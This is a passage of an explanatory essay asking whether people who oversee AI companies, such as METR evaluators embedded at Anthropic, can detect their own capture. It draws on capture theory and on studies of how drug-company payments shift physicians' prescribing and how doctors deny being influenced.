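# Can the people who oversee AI companies detect their own capture?

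## What capture means, and who oversees AI companies

Economists and lawyers call it capture when the people who oversee an industry come to serve its interests. The classic cases involve government agencies and the firms they regulate. A few companies now build the most powerful AI systems, and the people who oversee these companies often have ties to them through money, jobs or friendship.

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, brought six employees of METR into its offices. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Its six employees use company equipment and have much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant quantity of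 free tokens, the units in which those companies sell the use of their models. It calls accurate and impartial assessment its highest priority. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, a passage that a critic, SE Gyges (2026), quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Suppose someone asks one of the six evaluators whether these surroundings have influenced their judgement, and the evaluator sincerely says no. Nobody has shown otherwise, and the company does not pay the evaluator a salary, which would be the most obvious route to influence. The answer's value as evidence depends on how capture works and whether people can detect it in themselves.

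An overseer is anyone whose role is to judge or restrain an AI company, and overseers fall into three groups. The first is directors and the trustees that some companies have added, who sit within the company's own legal structure. They hold the most direct power, since a board can dismiss a chief executive or refuse a plan. The second is outside evaluators, who examine models and safety practices and publish what they find. They cannot give orders, and companies generally invite them in. METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for taking part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Under the October arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories, and it decides what falls into them. The third group is government officials and their advisers, who write and enforce rules or counsel the people who do, and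 only they can bind a company from outside against its will.

A tie is any payment, equity, job prospect, access, friendship or shared community that links an overseer to the company they oversee. All three groups have such ties. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives an example among officials: Cédric O, formerly France's secretary of state for digital transition, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral.

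### Forms of capture

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) defines capture strictly, as a process that repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Kwak then shows how hard this definition is to apply. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in the courts, the federal office that supervised national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. That freed Citibank from California's law, and the Supreme Court deferred to the office. This looks like capture, but an honest official could also have believed that sparing banks from fifty sets of state fee limits would make credit cheaper, or could simply have read the statute that way.

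The strict definition is hard to apply to a single overseer's judgement because people can rarely agree on what the public interest required at the time, and a friendship can influence an overseer without any company intending it. A looser definition avoids both problems by treating capture as a lasting shift in an overseer's judgement or action towards the interests of the party overseen. The shift is relative to what the same person would have concluded without the tie, and it must be lasting so that an occasional lenient verdict doesn't count.

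Capture also comes in degrees. Kwak separates strong capture, which produces regulation that harms the public, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. A weakly captured evaluator would still publish useful reports, but they would be a little milder than the evidence warranted. A strongly captured evaluator would leave the public worse off than having no evaluator, because its reports would falsely reassure readers.

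The oldest explanation of capture is material gain. The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this idea to large technology firms. The gains from a favourable rule go to a few companies while the costs are spread over everyone else, so the companies try harder to influence the rules. Bribery is the crudest method, but firms can also gain influence when an agency depends on them for its budget, when they support legislators who then pressure the agency, or when an official hopes for a better-paid job in the industry. An evaluator who depends on a company's fees is in a similar position. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from within,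 though Anthropic grants that pooled or government funding would be better.

Material gain does not fit the six METR employees well, and Kwak doubts that it fully explains the conduct of bank regulators before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In 2008 the economist Willem Buiter, whom Kwak quotes, described officials "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of those they regulate, and called this cognitive regulatory capture. Kwak prefers the term "cultural capture" because this kind of capture works through shared, unstated understandings. Both terms describe much the same thing, which is capture through the overseer's sincere beliefs, without a bribe or a conscious trade.

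Kwak describes three channels for it. One is group identity. Regulators more readily adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as one of their own. In the experiments behind this claim, strangers sorted into groups by some trivial attribute give more money to members of their own group and punish them less. Officers in training in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers, although platoons had been assigned at random. In Kwak's example from banking, an executive mistook a resident bank supervisor for one of the consumer-protection officials visiting that day, and the supervisor replied, "No, I'm one of you."

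Status is another channel, because people defer to those of high standing even when that standing is irrelevant. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. An evaluator who questions a famous AI researcher about the researcher's own model might well defer in the same way, though some of that deference would be reasonable, since the researcher knows more about the model.

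The last channel is relationships, which means that people are drawn to positions held by others in their social network. Kwak distinguishes this from identity with the example of an official who firmly sees herself as a civil servant, opposed to the private interests a bank's lawyer represents, but who will still see the lawyer outside work because their children go to the same school.

Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. People form any given belief for several reasons, and non-rational influence works best on beliefs that already have decent arguments behind them. Kwak still thinks dropping the idea would be a mistake, because rules that guard only against self-interest protect the process from bribery but not from other kinds of influence. That seems right, but a charge that nobody can prove is also hard to rebut, and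 a critic can level it at any overseer who happens to agree with a company.

Information capture can happen without any change in the overseer's sympathies. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the phrase in 2010 for a tactic in which interest groups flood American agencies with complex material, exploiting the agencies' legal duty to consider every submission. Overseers of AI companies more often have too little information, because the company holds the evidence. Even an evaluator with flawless judgement would reach the company's conclusion after seeing only the evidence that supports it. This evaluator would truthfully deny being biased, but the public would be no safer.

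Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents employee-like access as a way to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. This makes sense as a remedy for information capture, but it also places evaluators among the company's staff, where group identity and friendship have the most time to influence them. Employee-like access may therefore reduce one form of capture while increasing evaluators' exposure to another.

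Nobody knows how common any of this is among AI overseers. Birhane and colleagues call capture by AI companies poorly defined and understudied. They use the word broadly, to cover influence over academic research and the press as well as regulators, and sort it into 27 mechanisms. They counted 249 instances of those mechanisms in 100 news articles, but they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and a count of press reports cannot show whether a particular official or evaluator has been captured.

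### Corruption, conflicts of interest and honest agreement

A corrupt overseer knowingly makes a trade and has to lie when questioned about it, so investigators can look for the payment or for inconsistencies in the story. A reputation for honesty is good protection against corruption, but it protects much less against cultural capture, because a culturally captured overseer has no need to lie.

A conflict of interest is a situation that creates a risk of biased judgement, whether or not any bias results. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, a conflict implies no wrongdoing, and a researcher can often keep the financial interest and continue the work under safeguards. The interest doesn't have to be financial. The British university Royal Holloway (2025) includes the interests of partners and relatives in its definition. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since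 renamed Coefficient Giving, required the staff who investigate grants to list close friends, former employers and mentors if these might overlap with their grantmaking.

Royal Holloway also requires its staff to act impartially and to be seen as impartial. Auditors call these independence in fact, which is freedom from improper influence, and independence in appearance, which is looking free of it to a reasonable outsider. An evaluator with close friends at Anthropic could have the first and lack the second. SE Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to step aside under the standard for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Such ties raise serious concerns about appearance and risk, but they do not prove that anyone's judgement has changed.

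An overseer sometimes sides with a company because the company is right. Kwak treats persuasion by argument and evidence as entirely proper, so agreement alone is not a sign of capture. Disagreement does not prove that an overseer is free of capture either. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is an adverse finding, meaning a published conclusion that the company would have preferred not to see. It is evidence that METR does not merely repeat what Anthropic wants, but it cannot rule out weak capture, because nobody knows what reviewers who were strangers to Anthropic would have written.

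### Two hard cases

It is hard to tell persuasion from capture when only the company holds the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

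An evaluator in that position might come round to the company's view for good. Under the definition above, this lasting shift in the company's favour would be capture even if the evidence for it was excellent. The definition should therefore count a shift as capture only to the extent that the evidence doesn't explain it. If a competent stranger would have drawn the same conclusion from the same documents, the evaluator is still independent.

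The condition is hard to apply because readers cannot see the documents. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Such evidence leaves the most room for a reading favorable to Anthropic. It is also unclear which reading that would be, since a finding of rapid acceleration might alarm legislators but please investors.

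The other hard case is an overseer who has shifted towards somebody other than the company. Kwak notes that some critics accuse the US Environmental Protection Agency of capture by environmental groups, a charge that other scholars reject. People who seek work at such an agency probably already hold strong views about the environment. Likewise, an AI evaluator might take on the outlook of a donor, or of the community of researchers and philanthropists who fear a catastrophe from AI, and might then judge companies too harshly. This is a loss of independence, but it is not capture as defined here, because the shift does not favour the party overseen. Identity, status and friendship could cause it as easily as they could cause capture.

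The two kinds of influence can also overlap. SE Gyges traces part of METR's funding, through an intermediary, to a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. If a funder holds a stake in the company, or if evaluators and company staff belong to the same community, loyalty to the funder or the community may favour the company. Evidence about the particular case is needed to show which way judgement has shifted, and a check that looks only for leniency would miss errors in the other direction.

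### The argument from medicine to AI

The case against relying on an overseer's own word comes largely from research on physicians and the drug companies that pay them. It has four premises:

1. Ties shift professional judgement.
2. The people affected usually do not notice.
3. Introspection cannot correct this, so an honest effort to search one's own mind for bias does not reliably find it.
4. AI overseers resemble the professionals studied closely enough for the findings to carry over.

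If all four hold, an overseer's sincere self-assessment is weak evidence of independence, meaning that captured overseers would call themselves independent almost as often as independent ones would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 in 100 independent overseers would do so, and 90 in 100 captured ones. An observer who was 70 per cent confident that an evaluator was independent would become 71 per cent confident after hearing the evaluator say so.

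Those two figures are so close because people don't notice that their judgement has shifted, and introspection doesn't help them notice. The claim that ties shift judgement gives the observer a reason not to start at 99 per cent, where the evaluator's answer would hardly matter. Either point applies to the people who oversee AI companies only if their situation resembles that of doctors.

An admission would be more informative than a denial. With the same invented numbers, an evaluator who said "yes, I think they have influenced me" would raise the observer's estimate of the chance of capture from 30 to 46 per cent.

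## How industry payments change what physicians prescribe

The premise that ties to industry shift professional judgement is easiest to test in American medicine, where anyone can look up what a drug company gave a doctor and what that doctor prescribed. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug companies to report their payments to physicians. Reporting began nationwide in August 2013 and the records went online in September 2014, according to *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*. The database, Open Payments, covers speaking and consulting fees, travel and meals, and generally shows which drug the company was promoting.

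The prescription data come from Medicare Part D, the US government's drug coverage for older and disabled people. The government publishes how often each doctor prescribed each drug each year and what those prescriptions cost. To protect patients' privacy, it leaves out any record with fewer than 11 claims (filled prescriptions or refills).

Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, joined the two sources for the whole country. They matched doctors by name and postal code because the law forbade the government to release the identification number that would have linked the records directly. Of 725,169 physicians with Medicare prescriptions in 2013, they found that 341,644 had received payments in the second half of that year. The median recipient got $138, while the mean was $1,750 because a few doctors received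 very large sums. More recent data in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (2026) put the share of recipients higher, at 73.7 per cent of physicians who prescribe under Part D, with recipients averaging $2,697 a year.

Before these databases existed, researchers mostly had to survey doctors about their dealings with companies or study a single hospital. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 19 studies, most of which used these older methods, with a median sample of 206. Open Payments let researchers use samples of hundreds of thousands without relying on anyone's memory of who paid for meals.

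### Meals and prescriptions

*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) tested whether doctors who accepted a meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over the alternatives. It covered 279,669 physicians who prescribed in at least one of four drug classes, and it tracked the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each class. Meals made up 95 per cent of the payments and cost less than $20 on average. After adjustment for specialty, practice setting, prescribing volume and demographics, accepting a single meal was associated with higher odds of prescribing each of the four drugs.

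An odds ratio says little until one knows how common the drug was to begin with. Nebivolol, a blood-pressure drug, made up 33 of every 1,000 prescriptions in its class, which is odds of 33 to 967. The odds ratio after one meal was 1.70, and multiplying gives odds of about 58 to 1,000, or 55 prescriptions in every 1,000. The same arithmetic for all four drugs gives these figures:

| Promoted drug | Prescriptions per 1,000 in its class | Odds ratio after one meal | Implied prescriptions per 1,000 |
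| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 88 | 1.18 | 102 |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 33 | 1.70 | 55 |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 16 | 1.52 | 24 |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 6 | 2.18 | 13 |

The last column is approximate because the starting shares are averages over all the doctors, including those who ate the meals. Desvenlafaxine has the largest odds ratio but the smallest absolute change, about 7 extra prescriptions per 1,000, because so few doctors prescribed it.

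DeJong and colleagues describe their result as an association, not a causal effect, and the dates in their data support that caution. The meals took place between August and December 2013, but the prescription data covered the whole year, so some of the prescribing came before the meals.

Other researchers have repeatedly found the same association. In *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. Payments were associated with more prescribing in 89 of the analyses, and every study found this association in at least one analysis. However, the reviewers judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias, and they could not rule out that journals had been less willing to publish null results.

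The most recent review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026), covers ten studies of pain treatment, where overprescribing can lead to dependence and overdose. Nine of the studies concern opioids and one concerns gabapentinoids, another class of painkiller. All 38 comparisons between doctors pointed towards more or costlier prescribing by those with more exposure to companies. Another six comparisons, on hospital rules that restrict marketing, pointed towards less. The reviewers pooled the two studies that measured spending in the same way and found that doctors who had received opioid-related payments accounted for $4,785 more in opioid spending a year than doctors who had not (95 per cent confidence interval $2,162 to $7,408).

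The 38 results all agree, but they are far from independent. All ten studies used American data from 2013 to 2019, mostly from the same two databases, and many doctors appear in several of the studies. Any flaw in those databases would affect the studies that used them. Gharbia and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for the volume and cost of prescribing and low for the strength of the doses.

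### Companies choose whom they pay

Sales representatives with limited lunch budgets have little reason to spend them on doctors who rarely treat the disease their drug is for. If companies seek out heavy prescribers, the doctors who receive lunches will prescribe more of the drug than other doctors do, even if the lunches have no effect. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the prescribing leads to the payment. A related problem is confounding, in which some other fact about the doctor explains both the payment and the prescribing. Perlis and Perlis give the example of physicians with academic posts, who may use newer and costlier treatments and may also be more available to companies as speakers and consultants.

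This objection also weakens two kinds of evidence that seem to answer it. In their review, Mitchell and colleagues list 25 studies that found a dose-response relationship, meaning that larger or more frequent payments went with more prescribing, and they take this as a sign of causation. But companies that court heavy prescribers would presumably court the heaviest ones most, which would produce the same pattern. Perlis and Perlis found that the top fifth of neurologists by payments cost Medicare $2,931 more per patient than neurologists without payments, while the gap for general surgeons was $27. Part of the neurologists' gap may reflect practices that specialise in diseases with expensive drugs.

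The other kind of evidence is timing. If payments in one year predict prescriptions in the next, the payments at least came first. But doctors' habits are stable, so those who prescribed a drug heavily last year will probably do so again, whether or not they are paid.

*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* (Inoue, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2021) examined 145,587 physicians who prescribed diabetes drugs under Medicare. In 2016, companies made payments related to long-acting insulin to 51,851 of them. The study used propensity score matching to pair 51,295 of these physicians with others who had received nothing but had a similar estimated chance of being paid, given their sex, specialty, years in practice and medical school. In 2017, the physicians who had received payments averaged 134.5 claims for long-acting insulin and their matches averaged 76.8,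 a difference of 57.8.

Matching doctors on those four characteristics doesn't account for how many diabetic patients each one has. When Inoue and colleagues returned to the full sample and also adjusted for each doctor's total diabetes prescriptions in 2016, the difference fell from 57.8 claims to 3.9. This adjustment may remove a little too much, because payments in 2016 or earlier could already have raised the 2016 figures. But total diabetes prescribing depends mainly on how many diabetic patients a doctor has, which a free lunch doesn't change, so the true effect is probably much closer to 3.9 than to 57.8.

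The remaining difference is still about 5 per cent of what the unpaid doctors prescribed, and it came with $2,820 more in insulin spending per doctor. Companies had spent an average of about $430 on each doctor they paid, and only about $136 of that on food. If the remaining difference is causal, it would help explain why companies buy doctors lunch.

In a separate analysis, Inoue and colleagues looked only at doctors with no recorded prescriptions for long-acting insulin in 2016, whom companies could hardly have picked for prescribing it heavily. Those who received payments had 3.6 more claims for it in 2017 than those who did not. Because the public files omit small numbers, some of these doctors may have written up to ten prescriptions for it in 2016. Inoue and colleagues also acknowledge that some doctors might attend a company's event because they already want to prescribe its insulin.

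### Comparing doctors with themselves

Researchers can adjust only for what they can measure. A stronger method compares each doctor with the same doctor at another time. The statistical model includes a separate term for each physician, called a physician fixed effect, which accounts for whatever stays constant about that person, such as training, temperament or a general preference for new drugs. Researchers can then test whether the doctor prescribes differently after a recent payment than without one.

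In *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) used both methods on Medicare patients with newly diagnosed cancer. They chose four treatments that good practice would largely avoid. Guidelines discourage two of them: denosumab, a bone-strengthening drug, for prostate cancer that still responds to hormone treatment, and white-cell growth factors for patients whose chemotherapy carries little risk of infection. The other two were poor value: nab-paclitaxel, which costs much more than ordinary paclitaxel and works no better in breast or lung cancer, and branded drugs prescribed when a cheaper equivalent exists. The researchers counted a doctor as paid if the manufacturer had made any payment related to the drug in the year before the patient's diagnosis. Median payments ranged from $60 to $156.

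Among patients whose oncologists had received no payment for denosumab, 314 in 1,000 got the drug. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of getting it were 2.07 times as high for patients of paid oncologists. That implies about 487 patients in 1,000, or 173 more. The number of patients does not double with the odds because the drug was already common.

A direct estimate of the adjusted difference gives almost the same answer, 175 per 1,000. When the researchers compared oncologists with themselves, however, it dropped to 74. The four treatments came out as follows, in extra patients per 1,000 who received the drug when the oncologist had a recent payment:

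| Treatment | Comparing different doctors | Comparing the same doctor over time (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denosumab | +175 | +74 (+25 to +122) |
| White-cell growth factors | +58 | +4 (−3 to +11) |
| Nab-paclitaxel | +76 | +17 (+9 to +25) |
| Branded drug | −46 | +12 (−60 to +85) |

If the figure of 74 is causal, payments account for about 219 of the 1,466 patients in the study who received denosumab from a paid oncologist. The estimate is imprecise because the median oncologist in this group had only one patient, which leaves nothing to compare. The result therefore depends on the minority of oncologists who saw several patients, some after a payment and some not.

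The null result for white-cell growth factors is more informative than the one for branded drugs. The growth-factor study had 271,485 patients and a narrow interval, so any effect of recent payments on the same doctor's choices must be very small. For branded drugs, the interval is so wide that a large effect in either direction remains possible. The branded-drug results also show that confounding can hide influence as well as imitate it. When different doctors were compared, those who received payments used the branded version less. The researchers suggest this may be because oncologists at academic hospitals receive more payments, while the hospitals push cheaper versions.

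Estimates that use physician fixed effects can overstate or understate the influence of payments. An oncologist who has just become interested in denosumab might both accept a dinner invitation and start prescribing the drug, and the model would attribute the whole change to the dinner. If years of payments have already made a doctor prefer nab-paclitaxel, and one more lunch adds nothing, the model treats that preference as a fixed trait of the doctor and the estimate shows no effect. Mitchell and colleagues consider the within-doctor estimates sounder, but say they may understate the total influence of payments. They conclude only that payments and prescribing are associated.

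Before-and-after designs compare how prescribing changed among doctors who received payments and doctors who did not. In Inoue and colleagues' insulin study, claims rose by 4.4 between 2016 and 2017 among doctors with payments and by 2.0 among those without, so the payments might explain the difference of 2.4 claims. Gharbia and colleagues describe a similar opioid study by Hadland and others, in which doctors with opioid-related payments in 2014 wrote 9.3 per cent more opioid prescriptions in 2015 than doctors without them. Measured as a change between the two years, the gap was 2.4 claims per doctor. In another opioid study, Zezza and Bachhuber matched doctors on their earlier prescribing and still found that payments were followed by a rise of 1,574 daily doses a year relative to doctors without payments. The rise was greater for larger payments, from 649 doses for payments under $45 to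 7,789 for payments above $327. Companies' preference for heavy prescribers could explain why doctors who receive more money prescribe more, but it less easily explains why their prescribing also rises more. That pattern could still arise if companies are good at spotting doctors whose prescribing is about to grow.

The 2023 cancer study cites Zezza and Bachhuber, together with work by the economists Carey, Lieber and Miller and by Agha and Zeltzer, as strong evidence that payments cause prescribing. *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks* (Agha and Zeltzer, 2022) studied anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, and focused on the large fees that companies pay a few doctors. After such a fee, both the doctor who received it and that doctor's peers prescribed more of the marketed drug. Over three years, payments raised prescriptions of the marketed anticoagulants by 23 per cent, and a quarter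 of the increase came through peers. Here too, a company might hire a doctor as a speaker just when that doctor and nearby colleagues are starting to favour the drug, in which case some of the increase would have happened without the fee.

Ideally, payments would vary for reasons unrelated to the doctor. *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. It uses conflict-of-interest policies at some academic medical centres, which also affected payments to doctors elsewhere, to differing degrees. A doctor's exposure to another institution's policy has no obvious connection with that doctor's preference among heart drugs, so the researchers could use it to estimate how payments affect prescribing. The method assumes that the policies influence outside doctors only through payments. Agha and Zeltzer's results give some reason to doubt this, since prescribing habits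 evidently spread between colleagues, and doctors at a centre with a strict policy might pass on new habits as well.

Grennan and colleagues also found that companies aim their payments at the doctors who respond most. The payments still influence those doctors, but the same money would change prescribing less if companies handed it out at random.

Together, these studies make it very likely that payments change what some doctors prescribe. The changes are usually much smaller than the raw comparisons suggest, and for some drugs they may be close to zero. This supports a modest version of the argument's first premise, that even cheap ties can shift some professional decisions.

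### Obligation, information and familiarity

A lunch with a sales representative could change a doctor's prescribing in at least three ways. The doctor might feel obliged to return the favour, even without any thought of a bargain, which psychologists call reciprocity. The representative might provide true but one-sided information that changes what the doctor believes about the drug. Or regular visits might make both the representative and the drug familiar, so that the drug comes to mind first.

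The remedy depends on why payments change prescribing. If doctors are mainly repaying gifts, an AI evaluator that accepts no money from AI companies, such as METR, has removed most of the danger. If the main cause is one-sided information or familiarity, the danger remains for anyone who spends months in a company's offices.

Open Payments can't settle the question by itself because it records how much a company spent on a doctor's meal, not what was said there. In the cancer study, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that small payments may have little effect on their own and may instead be markers of other contact, such as a sponsored meal where the company presents its drug. A doctor at such a meal might learn that regulators have approved denosumab broadly for patients with solid tumours, without learning that this kind of treatment has shown no benefit in hormone-sensitive prostate cancer.

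The pattern across the four treatments fits that explanation. Recent payments made no detectable difference to the use of white-cell growth factors in low-risk patients, which a prominent professional campaign had plainly told oncologists to avoid. The difference was largest for denosumab, where the leading guideline was indirect. Company information can influence doctors more when they lack a clear answer from elsewhere. Reciprocity could produce the same pattern, though, because a doctor who wants to help a company can do so more easily when it doesn't contradict a clear guideline.

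Results from doctors who received no gift separate the mechanisms better. A doctor who prescribes more after a colleague receives a consulting fee has no favour to repay, so the peer effects that Agha and Zeltzer found suggest that doctors are passing on information or following a colleague's example. The pain review describes similar evidence from a fixed-effects study by Beilfuss and Linde. Each promotional contact for patented opioids was associated with 0.71 more claims for patented opioids and 5.3 more for generic ones, from which the paying company would normally gain nothing. Doctors seem to have become more willing to prescribe opioids in general, which looks more like a changed belief than a returned favour. But claims for patented opioids increased proportionally more, by 13.3 per cent against 3.6 per cent for generics, so loyalty to the company's product may also have played a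 part.

The best evidence for reciprocity is that prescribing rises with the price of the meal. In Beilfuss and Linde's data, each extra dollar spent on a meal was associated with 0.01 more patented claims, and DeJong and colleagues found higher rates of prescribing after meals that cost more than $20. A more expensive meal is a bigger gift, but it doesn't change the facts about the drug. It may also last longer and leave more time for the sales talk, so this evidence doesn't fully separate reciprocity from persuasion either.

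Repeated contact is the hardest of the three to isolate. Inoue and colleagues found that every five additional meals were associated with 24 per cent more insulin claims, but each meal also brings another gift and another presentation, and companies may visit their best customers most. The duration of the influence offers a small clue. *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?* (Keetley, Zakaria and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that a payment's effect on prescribing lasts slightly longer than a year. A physician who had simply learned a useful fact would presumably keep using it. An effect that fades fits better with gratitude or familiarity, which weaken without further contact, although information about drugs also goes out of date.

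Keetley and colleagues tested a popular defence among doctors, that payments from rival companies cancel each other out. They studied 2,460 oncologists who regularly prescribed from classes with three competing drugs. Even in the class where it was most common, only 34.3 per cent had received payments for all three. Those oncologists prescribed differently from unpaid ones. In that class, a group of breast cancer drugs, ribociclib made up 3.3 per cent of their prescriptions, against 0.1 per cent among the unpaid, and it was also the drug with the highest average personal payments. The study compares different doctors, so the selection problem applies in full. It still shows that ties to every competitor do not guarantee balance, so an AI evaluator with friends at several rival companies may not be impartial either.

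### Whether the payments help patients

Many doctors defend these meetings as good for patients. A new drug can't help anyone until doctors hear about it, and companies have the motive and the money to tell them. If payments speed up the adoption of good treatments, a rise in prescribing is not by itself a sign of harm.

Economists have a version of this reply that doesn't depend on the quality of the sales talk. Companies with patents charge high prices, which lead doctors to prescribe a drug less than would be best for patients. Payments increase prescribing, and in the model in *No Free Lunch?* they can move it back towards the best level. Whether that leaves patients better off overall depends on which patients receive the extra prescriptions and what everyone pays for them.

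Agha and Zeltzer found that payments raised anticoagulant prescriptions both for patients whom guidelines recommend for treatment and for patients with medical reasons to avoid it. Some of the extra prescribing may well have helped, but the payments did not lead physicians to distinguish between the two groups, as good information should.

The cancer study tests more directly whether company information improves doctors' decisions. If it does, oncologists who receive payments should use discouraged and poor-value drugs less than their colleagues do. The researchers found that the same doctors used denosumab and nab-paclitaxel more after receiving payments, with no clear change for the other two drugs. They conclude that their results do not support the idea that payments improve prescribing. Denosumab can cause dangerously low calcium levels and bone death in the jaw, so extra prescriptions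 put patients who stand to gain nothing from the drug at risk of these harms.

This is good evidence against the claim that payments make doctors more discerning. But it cannot show that payments do harm on balance, because Mitchell and colleagues chose treatments that patients mostly shouldn't get. If the same lunches also led oncologists to use a valuable new drug sooner, a study of these four treatments would not have detected it. None of the 19 studies that Brax and colleagues reviewed, or of the ten on pain treatment, measured patients' health outcomes.

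The argument about capture doesn't depend on that answer. A doctor who learns of a good drug over lunch and prescribes it to the right patients has only been persuaded. Evidence against a doctor's independence comes from prescriptions for patients with medical reasons to avoid the drug, and from the extra courses of denosumab prescribed after a payment of about $63.

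## Whether people notice that a tie has influenced them

The study by Inoue and colleagues suggests that free lunches might lead a doctor to write about four extra insulin prescriptions a year. A doctor influenced in this way would have no easy way of finding out. The patients all have diabetes, each prescription has a medical reason, and the doctor never sees what he or she would have prescribed without the lunches. The change may be too small to see from inside one practice, so a doctor could miss it without vanity or self-deception.

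The argument from medicine also requires that people usually fail to notice when a tie has influenced them, and that introspection cannot correct this. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from surveys of doctors, and the evidence for the second comes mainly from psychology experiments.

### What doctors believe about themselves and their colleagues

Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, gave a confidential questionnaire to residents (doctors in specialist training) in their first two years at one American university, and 105 of 117 completed it. Sixty-one per cent stated that contact with industry did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent believed the same of other physicians. Thirteen residents thought it inappropriate to accept lunches at conferences and 18 thought it inappropriate to accept pens, but all of them had accepted the gifts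 they disapproved of.

*Physician attitudes toward industry* (Korenstein et al., 2010) surveyed 590 physicians and medical students at New York hospitals in 2008. ACP Internist's *Guidelines getting tougher on industry, but physicians are not* (2010) reported that about 36 per cent of the physicians thought gifts or food affected their own prescribing, and 52 per cent thought their colleagues were influenced. Korenstein told the magazine that this was almost precisely the 2001 result. That is true of what the doctors said about themselves, but the gap between their answers about themselves and about their colleagues had shrunk from 45 percentage points to 16, perhaps because the questions differed.

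Doctors elsewhere give similar answers. *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* reviewed 15 studies and found that in all of them doctors believed companies could influence their colleagues but not themselves. *Changes in Japanese physicians' relationships with the pharmaceutical industry* (Saito, Mukohara and colleagues, 2023) reported a national survey of 1,636 physicians, in which 89.7 per cent thought free stationery did not affect their prescribing and 75.8 per cent thought the same of meals. Yet 68.2 per cent considered it inappropriate to accept food from company representatives, so at least 44 per cent must have thought both that the meals were inappropriate and that they had no effect. These doctors were evidently not denying the influence just to defend accepting the meals.

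The gap between how doctors see themselves and how they see their colleagues does not prove that most doctors deceive themselves. If "other physicians" means the typical physician, then many of Steinman's residents must have been wrong, because the typical resident denied being influenced. But they may have either underrated the effect of promotion on themselves or overrated its effect on everyone else. And if they took the question to be whether promotion influences some other physicians, they could all have been right, since 39 per cent of them had not denied being influenced.

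Korenstein is sure that doctors underestimate the influence on themselves: "People in general are very poor at figuring out what influences them." That may well be right, but the survey could not show it. The psychologist Emily Pronin, whose experiments supply much of the evidence on this subject, notes in her 2007 review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, that people recognise bias in others and "even overestimate" it. Some of the gap may therefore come from doctors overestimating the influence on their colleagues.

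Doctors seem able to accept that unconscious bias exists without concluding that it affects them. *Physician Perspectives on Pharmaceutical Promotion* (Mooney, Austad and colleagues, 2025) resurveyed in 2024 people who had answered a survey as medical students or residents in 2011. The response rate was 33 per cent, and 291 people were matched to their earlier answers. *Most Docs Say It's Fine to Get Tiny Gifts From Pharma* (MedPage Today, 2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of those who replied in 2024 agreed that contact with sales representatives might bias doctors unconsciously, a belief that had not shifted since 2011. Over the same period, the share who thought doctors could get useful information from marketing rose from 66.3 to 76.9 per cent, and most respondents still found gifts under $50 acceptable. Eric Campbell, one of the researchers, says in an interview in *Promoting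 Drugs to Doctors* (Shaw, 2026) that doctors who are asked whether a gift would influence them "usually say no".

### Comparing denials with prescriptions

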